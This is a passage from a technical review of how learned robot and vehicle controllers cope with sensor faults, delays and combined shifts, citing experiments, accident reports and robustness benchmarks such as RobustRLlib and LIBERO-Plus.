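The investigation was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) what each sensor contributes and how long the system takes to alert the driver. Neither document states whether a learned policy or hand-written rules chose the cars' path. Glare would not have blinded radar, but the documents don't establish that radar would have prevented the crashes.

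A software update can disable several machines at once. In December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones shut off their own motors four minutes apart, at heights of 66 m and 56 m. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the official accident record, gives the probable cause as an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update". According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), faulty lidar readings made the software treat the drones as landed, and the new model lacked a backup sensor that the previous one had. A second lidar running the same update might have failed too. Neither account describes the controller as learned.

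In an earlier accident, in June 2019, the autopilot of an Aurora PAV test aircraft was clearly following a rule when it switched to "ground" mode in flight and slowed the rotors. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, found that vibration had triggered the aircraft's ground-sensing threshold. The vibration was stronger than any in the measurements used to set that threshold.

### Duration and dependence in traffic control

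In an early experiment, Rodrigues and Azevedo varied both how long sensor faults lasted and how many readings they removed at once. Their controller ran the lights at a simulated four-way junction, choosing every 10 seconds which group of traffic movements, called a phase, should have a green light. For each phase, it received the length of the longest queue in any of the phase's lanes and the time since the phase last had a green light. The faults could remove only the queue readings.

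The sensors were out of order for a sixth of the time in both main scenarios, but failures lasted 20 steps on average in one and 200 in the other. Either single lanes failed separately, or all readings for a phase failed together. The controllers experienced these failures during training. Some also used dropout, which randomly disables parts of the neural network while it learns. The table shows average travel times in seconds, with the spread over ten runs:

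| What fails | Network dropout | Failures of 20 steps | Failures of 200 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single lanes | No | 314.5 ± 13.1 | 258.6 ± 18.2 |
| Single lanes | Yes | 222.3 ± 3.0 | 233.4 ± 7.5 |
| Whole phases | No | 355.0 ± 18.2 | 436.8 ± 52.5 |
| Whole phases | Yes | 286.3 ± 13.7 | 280.8 ± 31.0 |

With working sensors, the controller's average was 202.0 seconds. A conventional controller that responds to traffic averaged 300.4, also with working sensors.

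Longer failures raised the average travel time in two rows and lowered it in the other two, but results varied more between runs in all four. This is probably because long failures happen less often. If a step is 10 seconds, each sensor fails about 12 times in a four-hour episode in the first scenario but only about once in the second, so the result depends more on when the failure happens.

Failures that occurred together had a clearer effect. Travel times were 41 to 178 seconds longer when all the lanes in a phase failed together than when lanes failed separately, although each reading was missing for the same share of the time. In a phase with two lanes, independent failures remove both readings only 2.8% of the time, while a shared failure removes them 16.7% of the time. Different phases failed independently, so the experiment doesn't include a power cut that disables every sensor at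 the junction.

### Training with missing sensors

Dropout of network units made the traffic controllers more robust in every row. A related method, Sensor Dropout, removes whole sensors during training. *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (Liu, Siravuru and colleagues, 2017) used it for a simulated racing car with three inputs: position and speed data, laser scans and camera images. Training drew with equal probability from the seven combinations in which at least one sensor works.

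This method removes two of the three sensors in three sevenths of its draws, so the policy is often trained without, say, both laser and camera, as in thick dust. If each sensor instead failed independently 1% of the time, the policy would almost never be trained on that case. When Liu and colleagues added noise to the readings, this policy's score fell by 9.8%, compared with 51.7% for a controller that switched between three single-sensor policies, though the two also differed in design.

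Liu and colleagues deliberately excluded the loss of all three sensors from training, so the policy never learns how to respond to it. No policy can steer well without any information, but braking may still be much better than holding the accelerator. Training with missing sensors also prepares the policy only for the kinds of fault it practises with. A frozen camera is a different fault from a missing one because it still delivers a normal-looking image.

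### Memory and overlapping plans

An agent with memory can estimate a missing reading from earlier ones. If the drone loses its lidar, it can estimate its height from the last good reading and its speed of descent. If the speed is off by 0.1 m/s, the height estimate is off by 0.2 m after two seconds and by 2 m after 20. This works only if the fault ends soon or the speed sensors don't fail along with the lidar.

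Many robot arms already have another kind of short memory. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) studied policies that plan several moves from each camera image and make a new plan before the old one runs out. Seven or eight plans usually cover each move, and the robot carries out their weighted average. In simulation, an arm always succeeded at putting a can into a bin when the images were good.

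When two of every seven images were blank, success fell from 100% to 51%. A single stale image or a short run of frozen images lowered success by at most 8 percentage points. A briefly frozen image is only a few moves old, so it still shows the can in nearly the right place, while a blank image doesn't show the can. Because the freezes were short, the result doesn't mean a robot could work with a camera frozen for the whole task.

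Jiang replaced the average with the median, which raised the success rate from 51% to 69% when two of the seven images were blank. Suppose five plans put the gripper between 10.0 and 10.2 cm from the edge of the table and two faulty ones put it at 30 cm. The average is nearly 16 cm, but the median stays between 10.0 and 10.2 cm. As long as fewer than half of the plans are faulty, the median stays within the range of the good ones, however large the errors are. This assumption limits the number of faults instead of their size, so it covers dropouts that a small error bound excludes.

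The median couldn't restore full performance, because a policy given a blank image often outputs a wrong move within the range of the good ones. With three blank images in seven, the median raised success only from 12% to 18.5%, and with four, the robot always failed. The blank-image tests covered one simulated task.

If a fault shifts every plan by the same amount, the median shifts by that amount too. Jiang proves that no method that only compares the plans with one another can detect such a shift. An adversarial patch, a pattern placed in the scene to mislead the policy, came close to this case because it affected every image in nearly the same way. Success was 19% with either the average or the median of the plans. A stronger patch left the robot with 4% success, but one monitor that looks for disagreement between plans never raised an alarm, and another raised one in 2% of episodes.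 Repeated readings from one camera therefore protect against an occasional bad image but not a lasting fault.

### Backup sensors

*Optimizing Sensor Redundancy in Sequential Decision-Making Problems* (Nüßlein, Zorn and colleagues, 2024) considers faults that last for a whole episode, where memory helps less. Its method chooses which sensors to back up within a fixed budget. The paper assumes that if a sensor fails with probability d, the probability that it and its backup both fail is d².

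Assuming that sensors fail independently is most misleading when the sensors are reliable. If each sensor's failure rate d is 10% and a tenth of failures have a common cause, the joint failure rate for two sensors is about 1.8% instead of 1%. If d is 1%, the joint rate is 0.108% instead of 0.01%. A designer could keep the method and replace d² with an estimate of the joint failure rate. Using different kinds of sensors as backups can lower that rate. For example, a pressure-based altimeter doesn't share a lidar's optical problems, but both may still depend on the same battery and software.

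To save computation, Nüßlein and colleagues also estimate returns only for cases in which at most two sensors fail. Like the cap on degraded steps, this limit excludes cases in which a single cause disables three sensors, even if such a failure is more likely than two separate faults.

### Finding and repairing the faulty sensor

A robot can also look for the faulty sensor and stop using it. In *Detect, Reject, Correct*, Lee, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated arm to insert a peg using colour images, depth images, force readings and its own position. Their model reconstructs each input from all of them. If the largest reconstruction error is high enough, it rejects that input and relies on the rest. This correction raised the arm's success rate from 29.3% to 80.7% with corrupted colour images and from 0.7% to 82.0% with corrupted depth images, but it did not help with corrupted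 force readings.

The method assumes that only one input is faulty and that the reading of the arm's own position is always correct. But the colour and depth images came from the same camera, so a knock to it would corrupt both, and the model would reject at most one of them.

Ziegler and colleagues added fault diagnosis to a finished walking policy without changing the policy. They modeled its commands simply, as a regular gait plus a separate contribution from each sensor. When the commands depart from their normal pattern, the method identifies the faulty sensor as the one whose contributions push them furthest in the abnormal direction. It then either replaces that sensor's reading with its normal value for that point in the stride, or estimates a constant offset and subtracts it.

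The tests covered 37 simulated faults, including offsets, stuck readings, drift, dropout and spikes, and the method identified the right sensor in 27. Ziegler and colleagues tested repair on 20 of the faults, in 640 episodes with and without a push:

| Repair | Episodes in which the robot walked |
| --- | --- |
| None | 259 (40%) |
| Diagnosis from earlier runs with the same fault | 429 (67%) |
| Diagnosis during the run | 382 (60%) |
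| Correct sensor known in advance | 451 (70%) |

The method raised no false alarms in 64 episodes without a fault. Diagnosis from earlier runs raised walking from 32% to 76% on the faults that Ziegler and colleagues had selected after seeing how well an early version handled them. It raised walking from 47% to 60% on the other faults, which is a better guide to how the method would handle new ones.

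Persistence helps this method because a lasting fault leaves a consistent pattern. Simultaneous faults, which Ziegler and colleagues leave to future work, are a problem because the method repairs only one sensor. The diagnosis also relies on the contact sensor in the front left foot to track the robot's place in its stride, so a fault there disturbs the reference for every other sensor. When that sensor was faulty, the robot walked in 71 of 96 episodes with repair and 76 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

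If the fault is permanent, the agent can learn a new policy. Schoepp, Taghian and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms*, tried this on simulated robots. For an arm with a corrupted sensor, discarding the old network and starting again worked best, presumably because the old network had learned to rely on that sensor. Relearning can work however many sensors fail together, provided the remaining readings are sufficient for the task and the agent still receives correct rewards.

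Both diagnosis and relearning take time. Recovery in Schoepp and colleagues' experiments took minutes in simple tasks and days in complex ones. Diagnosis in the walking robot allowed repairs to begin only after about 5.5 seconds, while a drone that cuts its motors at 66 m reaches the ground in less than four seconds.

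## Several kinds of shift at once: benchmark results

A robot with a faulty sensor can also have a worn joint or a slow processor. Most robust methods target one kind of shift, and their designers usually tested them only on that kind. Recent benchmarks test the same methods on other kinds, and a few benchmarks combine several kinds at once.

### A late command and a slippery joint

Suppose a controller pulls a robot's arm back to a target position. If x is the arm's distance from the target and v its speed, the acceleration is

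−4v − 25x,

where 4v comes from friction and 25x from the controller. Now suppose the controller acts on a position that is 0.12 seconds old. The arm was then at about x − 0.12v, so the controller's pull becomes −25x + 3v. The extra 3v pushes the arm in the direction it is already moving, which cancels three quarters of the friction.

| Conditions | Friction left after the delay | What the arm does |
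| --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | 4 | settles |
| Friction halved | 2 | settles |
| Delay of 0.12 s | 1 | settles |
| Both | −1 | swings ever wider |

An exact calculation puts the longest safe delay at 0.18 seconds with full friction and 0.08 seconds with half.

A designer could build one uncertainty set with friction between 2 and 4 and no delay, and another with full friction and delays of up to 0.12 seconds. The controller is stable throughout both sets, but neither includes the combination of reduced friction and delay that makes it fail. Weakening the pull from 25x to 10x would keep the arm stable in all four cases, but the arm would respond more slowly. If the two shifts never occur together, this slower response is unnecessary.

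As with sensor faults, a common cause can make the two shifts happen together far more often than they would by chance. Heat, for example, can thin a joint's grease and slow the robot's processor.

Control engineers have long known about this problem. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (*An Introduction to Disk Margins*, 2020) describe a feedback loop that stays stable if the strength of its response alone changes to anything between 0.2 and 2.1 times the nominal value, or if its phase alone shifts by just under 45°, which a delay could cause. Yet a small change in both at once can make it unstable. They warn that automated design can improve both separate margins while making the controller less robust to joint changes. Their analysis covers linear controllers, but the warning is relevant to reinforcement learning, which is also an automated search through a rich class of controllers.

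### Pairs of shifts in learned policies

The clearest measurements of such interactions come from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested one of these models, OpenVLA-OFT, on pairs of shifts in simulation, with 2,000 trials per test. Let s₀ be the success rate without a shift, s₁ and s₂ the rates with one shift each, and s₁₂ the rate with both. Their measure of interaction is negative exactly when

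s₁₂ < s₁ × s₂ / s₀.

The model succeeded 97.1% of the time in normal conditions, 59.7% with a changed camera view and 37.2% with a changed starting pose. If each shift removed the same fraction of successes whether or not the other was present, the model would succeed about 23% of the time with both. Fei and colleagues found that success rates were consistently lower than this kind of prediction for the pairs of shifts they tested.

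*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on three selected combinations of perturbations. The average robustness score fell from 16.5 to 2.9 as the number of perturbation categories in a combination rose from one to three. The combinations contained different perturbations, so some of the fall may have occurred because the individual perturbations were harder.

Their training experiment gives more direct evidence on whether protecting against each shift separately is enough. Fine-tuning the model π0.5 on data with single shifts raised its score on one combination by 10.9 points. Fine-tuning it on data chosen for that combination raised the score by 31.8 points, with fewer successful training runs. The second dataset had the advantage of matching the test, which required the designer to know which combination to prepare for.

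Protection against one kind of shift may not carry over to another, even when each occurs alone. *RobustVLA* (2025) tested 17 perturbations of observations, actions, instructions and environments. Models designed to withstand visual perturbations were no more robust to the other kinds, and action perturbations reduced performance the most.

### The main comparison in RobustRLlib

RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, is the broadest comparison of robust reinforcement learning methods. Its main experiment covers 20 algorithms, 14 robust and six standard. Some learn online, by interacting with a simulator, and others offline, from a fixed set of recordings. The tasks involve walking, manipulation, navigation and driving.

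Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm with five random seeds and then tested the finished policies on 220 perturbation settings, with 20 episodes per setting. The settings change one factor at a time, such as gravity, body shape or motor strength. For the walking robots, the four severity levels change these quantities by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in either direction. To compare tasks, the benchmark rescales each return R:

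score = 100 × (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min),

where R_min and R_max are fixed reference returns for the task.

The robust methods scored higher on average at every level, but as the shifts grew, both groups' scores fell and the robust methods' advantage shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe. One possible reason is that training covered only mild shifts. For the walking robots, for example, domain randomization's training ranges extended only 10% either side of the nominal values, which included the mildest level but not the other three.

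Part of the advantage comes from the ordinary algorithms on which the robust methods build. The table compares each group of methods with its own base algorithms and with the average of all six standard ones. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals:

| Robust methods | Gain over own base algorithm | Gain over all standard algorithms | Methods in the first comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online, altered learning rule | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 | 3 |
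| Online, altered environment | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 | 2 |
| Offline, altered learning rule | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 | 1 |
| Offline, altered data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 | 1 |
| Offline, generative model of the dynamics | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 | 3 |

The generative methods have the largest gain in the second comparison, but all three build on the same strong offline algorithm. Most of their lead disappears when gains are measured against that algorithm.

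### Intended and actual strengths

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues compared kinds of shift on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, testing online and offline methods in the same 22 settings. Among the online methods, SAC with domain randomization did best under changed dynamics, as intended, and also under delays, which were not part of its training. ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against an adversary that alters the agent's observations, did best under observation shifts and also under action shifts. The best offline method varied with the kind of shift.

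A method's intended shift did not reliably predict where it would do best. It was still informative, since both leading online methods also ranked first in their intended categories, but other methods with the same intended shifts did not. Rankings may also differ between robots.

The differences can't be attributed to the uncertainty sets alone. ATLA-SA-PPO has a memory of the last 100 steps, so it can infer a lasting disturbance, and it penalises policies that react strongly to small changes in their observations. It also trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for plain PPO, its base algorithm, and 1 million for the SAC methods. Chen and colleagues kept the training length that the method's developers had chosen. More steps don't always take more computing time, though. On one walking task, 2 million steps of PPO took half as long as 1 million of SAC.

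An older benchmark, *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), gives another example of protection that didn't carry over. It tested policies from several methods on robots with changed masses and friction. One method, NR-MDP, trains against an adversary that interferes with the agent's actions. Its policies did worse than those of plain TD3 on four of five robots, averaged over all the physical settings.

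### Combined shifts on two robots

Chen and colleagues then tested the strongest online method, ATLA-SA-PPO, and the strongest offline robust method, RORL, on two combinations of shifts adapted from earlier robot studies. In the first, which used Hopper, the friction of the foot and other parts could fall to 0.38 times its normal value, and commands arrived one or two steps (8–16 milliseconds) late. The researchers also varied mass and motor strength, added noise to the motors and pushed the robot. The second used Pusher, a simulated arm that moves an object to a goal. Here they varied masses, joint damping, motor strength, sensor noise and the time between commands, and moved the goal by 25 cm.

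Under the combined shifts, both algorithms fell below half of their nominal scores, a larger drop than any single shift caused. Changed dynamics were the most harmful single shift on both robots. Latency was the second most harmful for Hopper and lowered its score by about two thirds, because a one-legged robot that reacts late falls over. For Pusher, the second most harmful was the moved goal, which lowered its score by about a quarter.

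These results don't establish an interaction like the one in the arm example. Latency alone cut Hopper's score to about a third, so a combined score below half wouldn't be surprising even if the shifts didn't make each other worse. To show an interaction, Chen and colleagues would need to compare the combined score with one predicted from the separate scores, as in the LIBERO-Plus experiment.

Some of the combinations may also be impossible for any policy to handle. On Pusher, the mass of the arm's links could rise to 32 times its normal value while motor strength fell to 0.18 times its normal value, making the motors about 180 times weaker relative to the arm's mass. Training a policy specifically for that arm would show how much of the lost score a better method could recover.

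### High rewards and broken safety limits

A policy can also score well yet fail in ways that matter more than the task. Chen and colleagues used five methods and three random seeds to train a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to walk and a simulated Franka arm to open a drawer. The two highest-scoring humanoid policies survived only about a quarter of their 20-second episodes when commands arrived 20–80 milliseconds late.

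On the drawer task, PPO with domain randomization succeeded in 99.6% of episodes but strained the joints' limits more than allowed in every one. SPiDR, the method that penalises disagreement between simulators, succeeded equally often and kept the strain within the allowed amount in 84% of episodes. The shifts included friction, mass, damping and delays beyond the training ranges, applied one at a time.

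This is strong evidence that reward is a poor measure of safety. A policy can be robust in the quantity it optimises and still fail in one that its designer left out of the objective. The evidence about the choice of uncertainty set is weaker, because SPiDR's training objective included the joint-limit cost and ordinary domain randomization's did not.

### Gravity and blurred images

To test scene shifts, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 to insert a battery into a computer mouse with two simulated arms. The policy kept 95% of its nominal performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 33% under the strongest image blur. The blur changed the images by 13%, while a change in brightness altered them about seven times as much and barely reduced performance.

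The size of a disturbance in pixels is therefore a poor guide to its effect, and a bound on the average change in the images would rank these two shifts in the wrong order. Performance here means how closely the arms followed a recorded demonstration, so 0.33 doesn't mean that the robot inserted the battery a third of the time. A different movement that works could also score lower.

### Which benchmarks link their faults

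RobustRLlib applies all the shifts in a combination at once but does not model dependence between them. Each shift has its own stream of random numbers, so a severe value of one does not change the probability of a severe value of another. In the Hopper test, friction and motor strength each fall in the lowest tenth of their ranges in 10% of episodes, and the delay is two steps in half of them. All three coincide in 0.5% of episodes, so a run of 20 episodes has about a 10% chance of including at least one such case. On a real robot, a common cause could make this combination frequent.

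*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 60 tasks. In some of them, quantities vary together, such as the distance to a door and the height of its handle, or an object's colour and its position. A method that trains on altered versions of past experience to weaken misleading correlations did better on these tasks than two other robust methods. The experiment had no version in which the same quantities varied independently, so it can't show how much the links between them mattered.

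Other links in the benchmark are convenient formulas. For a simulated four-legged robot, gravity and wind follow the same wave over training:

gravity = 14.715 + 4.905 sin(0.5i), wind = 1 + 0.2 sin(0.5i),

where i counts training episodes. This is a coupled set, since each value of gravity fixes the wind. But no ordinary weather doubles gravity, and gravity here averages one and a half times its value on Earth. The same construction makes more sense for Walker, a two-legged robot whose torso and feet grow and shrink together.

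The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (RRLS) varies up to three physical parameters, each within a fixed range, and tests policies on an evenly spaced grid of settings. Zouitine and colleagues call these uncertainty sets non-rectangular. That is correct across states, because the same mass applies in every state, but the parameters still vary independently of one another. The largest set for Ant, a four-legged robot, therefore lets one front leg be 300 times as heavy as the other, and the worst-case score may depend on such an extreme combination.

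| Benchmark | What it disturbs | Combinations in the main reported tests | Dependence between faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RobustRLlib | dynamics, actions, observations, rewards, delays, scenes | two robots with many shifts at once | none in the combined tests |
| Robust-Gymnasium | dynamics, actions, observations, rewards, scenes | mostly one channel at a time | yes, in some tasks |
| RRLS | masses and friction, or outside forces | up to three physical parameters | none |

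Newer benchmarks for vision-language-action models cover more disturbances. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan et al., 2026) has 19 perturbations and a condition that applies them all together. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) includes delayed and dropped commands as well as camera faults. It has ten visual perturbations but only two environmental ones, and its overall score weights each kind by its number of perturbations. A model could therefore improve its robustness score considerably without coping any better with a changed environment. In every benchmark, the designers' choice of perturbations affects which method appears most robust.

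### Which severities are realistic

Nearly all these tests are simulated, so their severity levels need to be compared with conditions on real machines. For the battery task, Chen and colleagues used hardware logs to make this comparison for two of the shifts. The real platform had an execution delay of 83 milliseconds and command noise of 0.020 radians (about 1.1°). Both correspond to the second of the four severity levels, so the first level is milder than the measured conditions and the third and fourth are more severe.

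An average over all four levels gives half its weight to conditions beyond those measurements. That could be appropriate for a safety test, because one operating point doesn't show how much a delay varies. Commands that usually take a robot 83 milliseconds might occasionally take twice as long when its computer is busy. To decide whether the third level belongs in an uncertainty set, a designer would need to know the longest delays in the logs and roughly what causes them.

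Chen and colleagues define severity separately for each task and factor, so the second level on this platform doesn't indicate how severe the second level is elsewhere. In one reaching task, motor strength is 0.4 times normal at the first level, 0.1 at the third and 2 at the fourth. The drop in the robust methods' advantage from 10.3 to 5.1 points therefore doesn't follow a common physical scale.

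Each factor needs its own check for realism. Gravity varies by less than 1% across the Earth's surface, so a 40% change can at most represent some other error, such as a wrongly modelled load. A damaged robot could more plausibly lose 40% of its motor strength. Whether strong blur is realistic depends on the camera's exposure time and how fast the arms move.

The two logged values also don't show which combinations are realistic. A designer could learn this by recording delay, command noise, temperature and friction at the same time. If long delays and low friction both occur when the robot is hot, a benchmark should sample them together.
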